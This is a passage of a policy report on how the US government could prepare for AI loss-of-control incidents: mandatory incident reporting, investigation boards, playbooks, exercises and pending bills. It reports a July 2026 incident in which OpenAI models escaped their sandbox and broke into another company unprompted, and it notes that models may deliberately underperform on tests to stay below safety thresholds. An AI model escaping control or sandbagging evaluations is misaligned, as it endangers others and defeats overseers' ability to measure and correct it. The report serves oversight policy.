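People can also ignore or cheat a trigger. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts thought the models in the July incident had crossed a line at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. AI models can also deliberately do badly when they realise they are being tested, which would keep the measured figure below the threshold. A president who set up the rule by memorandum could cancel it the same way. Congress would struggle to make the president's advisers meet, but it could follow the Pentagon's example and require a named secretary to sign a decision.

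### Reports that companies have to file

Officials now learn of most AI accidents only if a company chooses to tell them. Requiring companies to report accidents would give officials evidence that intelligence managers would find harder to dismiss than a few intercepted messages. The requirement matters most for accidents inside a company, because an outside victim can go public, as Hugging Face did, but a company can easily keep quiet about an accident that harmed nobody else. One OpenAI employee told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while", according to CNAS.

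AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* points out that the July incident would not have triggered a report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. The House discussion draft of the GAAIA would probably have required one, because it counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that developers would have 15 days from discovery to tell the testing office, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives were at imminent risk.

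If companies must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, the government may not hear until more than 15 days after it happens. OpenAI apparently learned that its models had escaped about a week after the event, so the government might not have heard until about 22 days after it. A company that monitors its models badly would get the most time, because it would take longer to discover an incident. CNAS therefore wants reports to describe how companies monitor their models as well as what went wrong.

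The closest precedent is a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). AI incidents may be even harder to define because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. Congress could avoid some of this delay by writing a short list of examples of AI incidents into law, such as a model getting onto the internet without permission.

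Employees could report incidents that their employers fail to report, if they could do so safely. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have let anyone report an incident confidentially, but would not have barred companies from firing employees who did.

Somebody also has to investigate the reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and technology executives starting in 2022, showed this can work. In 2023 Microsoft published a mistaken explanation of how Chinese hackers had got into government email, and the board's report the next year blamed the breach on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company. But the board's members worked part time and couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. They completed three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. Egan and colleagues want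 an AI board with full-time members and the power to issue subpoenas. This would fix both weaknesses but wouldn't prevent another dismissal.

### Plans, people and practice

Officials could also prepare for a crisis by listing their legal powers and deciding who may use them. Egan and colleagues call such lists policy playbooks. In June 2026 officials had to improvise when they used export controls against Anthropic. A playbook could have shown them what other powers they had and would have saved time, since an ordinary federal regulation can take two or three years. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues for emergency plans in case people lose control of an AI system.

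Plans go out of date quickly. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years. A plan can also lose its legal basis. The main powers of the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make AI companies report on their models, expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them a month later. Officials following a playbook from that August would have tried to use powers they no longer had. Somebody has to be responsible for the plan and check it at least once a year.

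Plans also need people who can carry them out. Labrador's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a reserve of technical experts who would already have security clearances, along with contracts the government could activate at once. But the people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it, and in a crisis their employer will want them too.

Regular exercises would keep plans and people up to date. Exercises have often had little effect, but two on AI in 2024 led to a guide to sharing information about AI incidents. The federal cyber security agency ran them with the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, and published the guide in January 2025. The exercises probably produced the guide because the agency that ran them was also responsible for writing it, whereas Crimson Contagion's findings needed action from people outside the health department.

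Staff turnover is a good argument for holding exercises every year. About two-thirds of the Trump officials who attended the 2017 pandemic exercise had left three years later, a loss of about 30 per cent a year. With yearly exercises, roughly 70 per cent of the players would still be in their jobs by the next one.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 there were three main bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. This would help settle which department is responsible for AI, which several had disputed all year. The bills differ more in what they would require people to do.

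| Bill | Main duty on companies | What officials would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Meet federal safety standards and let government evaluators work inside the company | Set the standards and test models before use |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Approve or refuse each model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Set up a system of outside evaluation |

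Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a model stays off the market until officials act, whereas normally it stays on the market if nobody acts on a warning. If officials are too busy to act, the company will press them for a decision, which is a powerful way to keep a subject on somebody's agenda. But the company wants approval, and a regulator with too few staff might give in to the pressure.

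The SAFE AI Act is the only one with Republican support. It would let the testing office limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require the companies to keep people in charge of AI research. The principals would need powers like these to carry out the choices in the indicator example. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in those 18 months.

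A power to block a model does not require anyone to consider using it. None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would require the principals or the president to discuss AI, so a warning from the new regulator would still need a sponsor in the White House.

### Secrecy and the dangers left over

Many of these proposals would give security officials a larger role in AI policy. These officials have good reasons to keep information secret, but secrecy stops outside groups from pressing them to act. This problem matters more for loss of control, which no permanent agency is clearly responsible for, than for encryption, which is the NSA's job. Egan and colleagues propose a quarterly report to Congress on AI, with a public unclassified version so that outsiders would at least know what to ask about.

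Trump's June memorandum orders security officials to adopt AI faster. If they have to guard against AI's dangers as well, they may well neglect that job because it slows them down. Giving the lead to Commerce doesn't remove the conflict, because that department's job includes promoting American business.

A crisis in one field can also leave no office responsible for other dangers, as the alarm over Mythos did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* argues that the main lesson of the July incident was that the models escaped and attacked another company without anyone directing them, not that they were skilled at hacking. A cyber office could repair every flaw they used without addressing that problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people, likewise concludes that AI risk does not belong to any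 single field.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the White House set out clearly which agency does what. A simple way to start would be to publish a list of the main dangers from AI, naming the official responsible for each.
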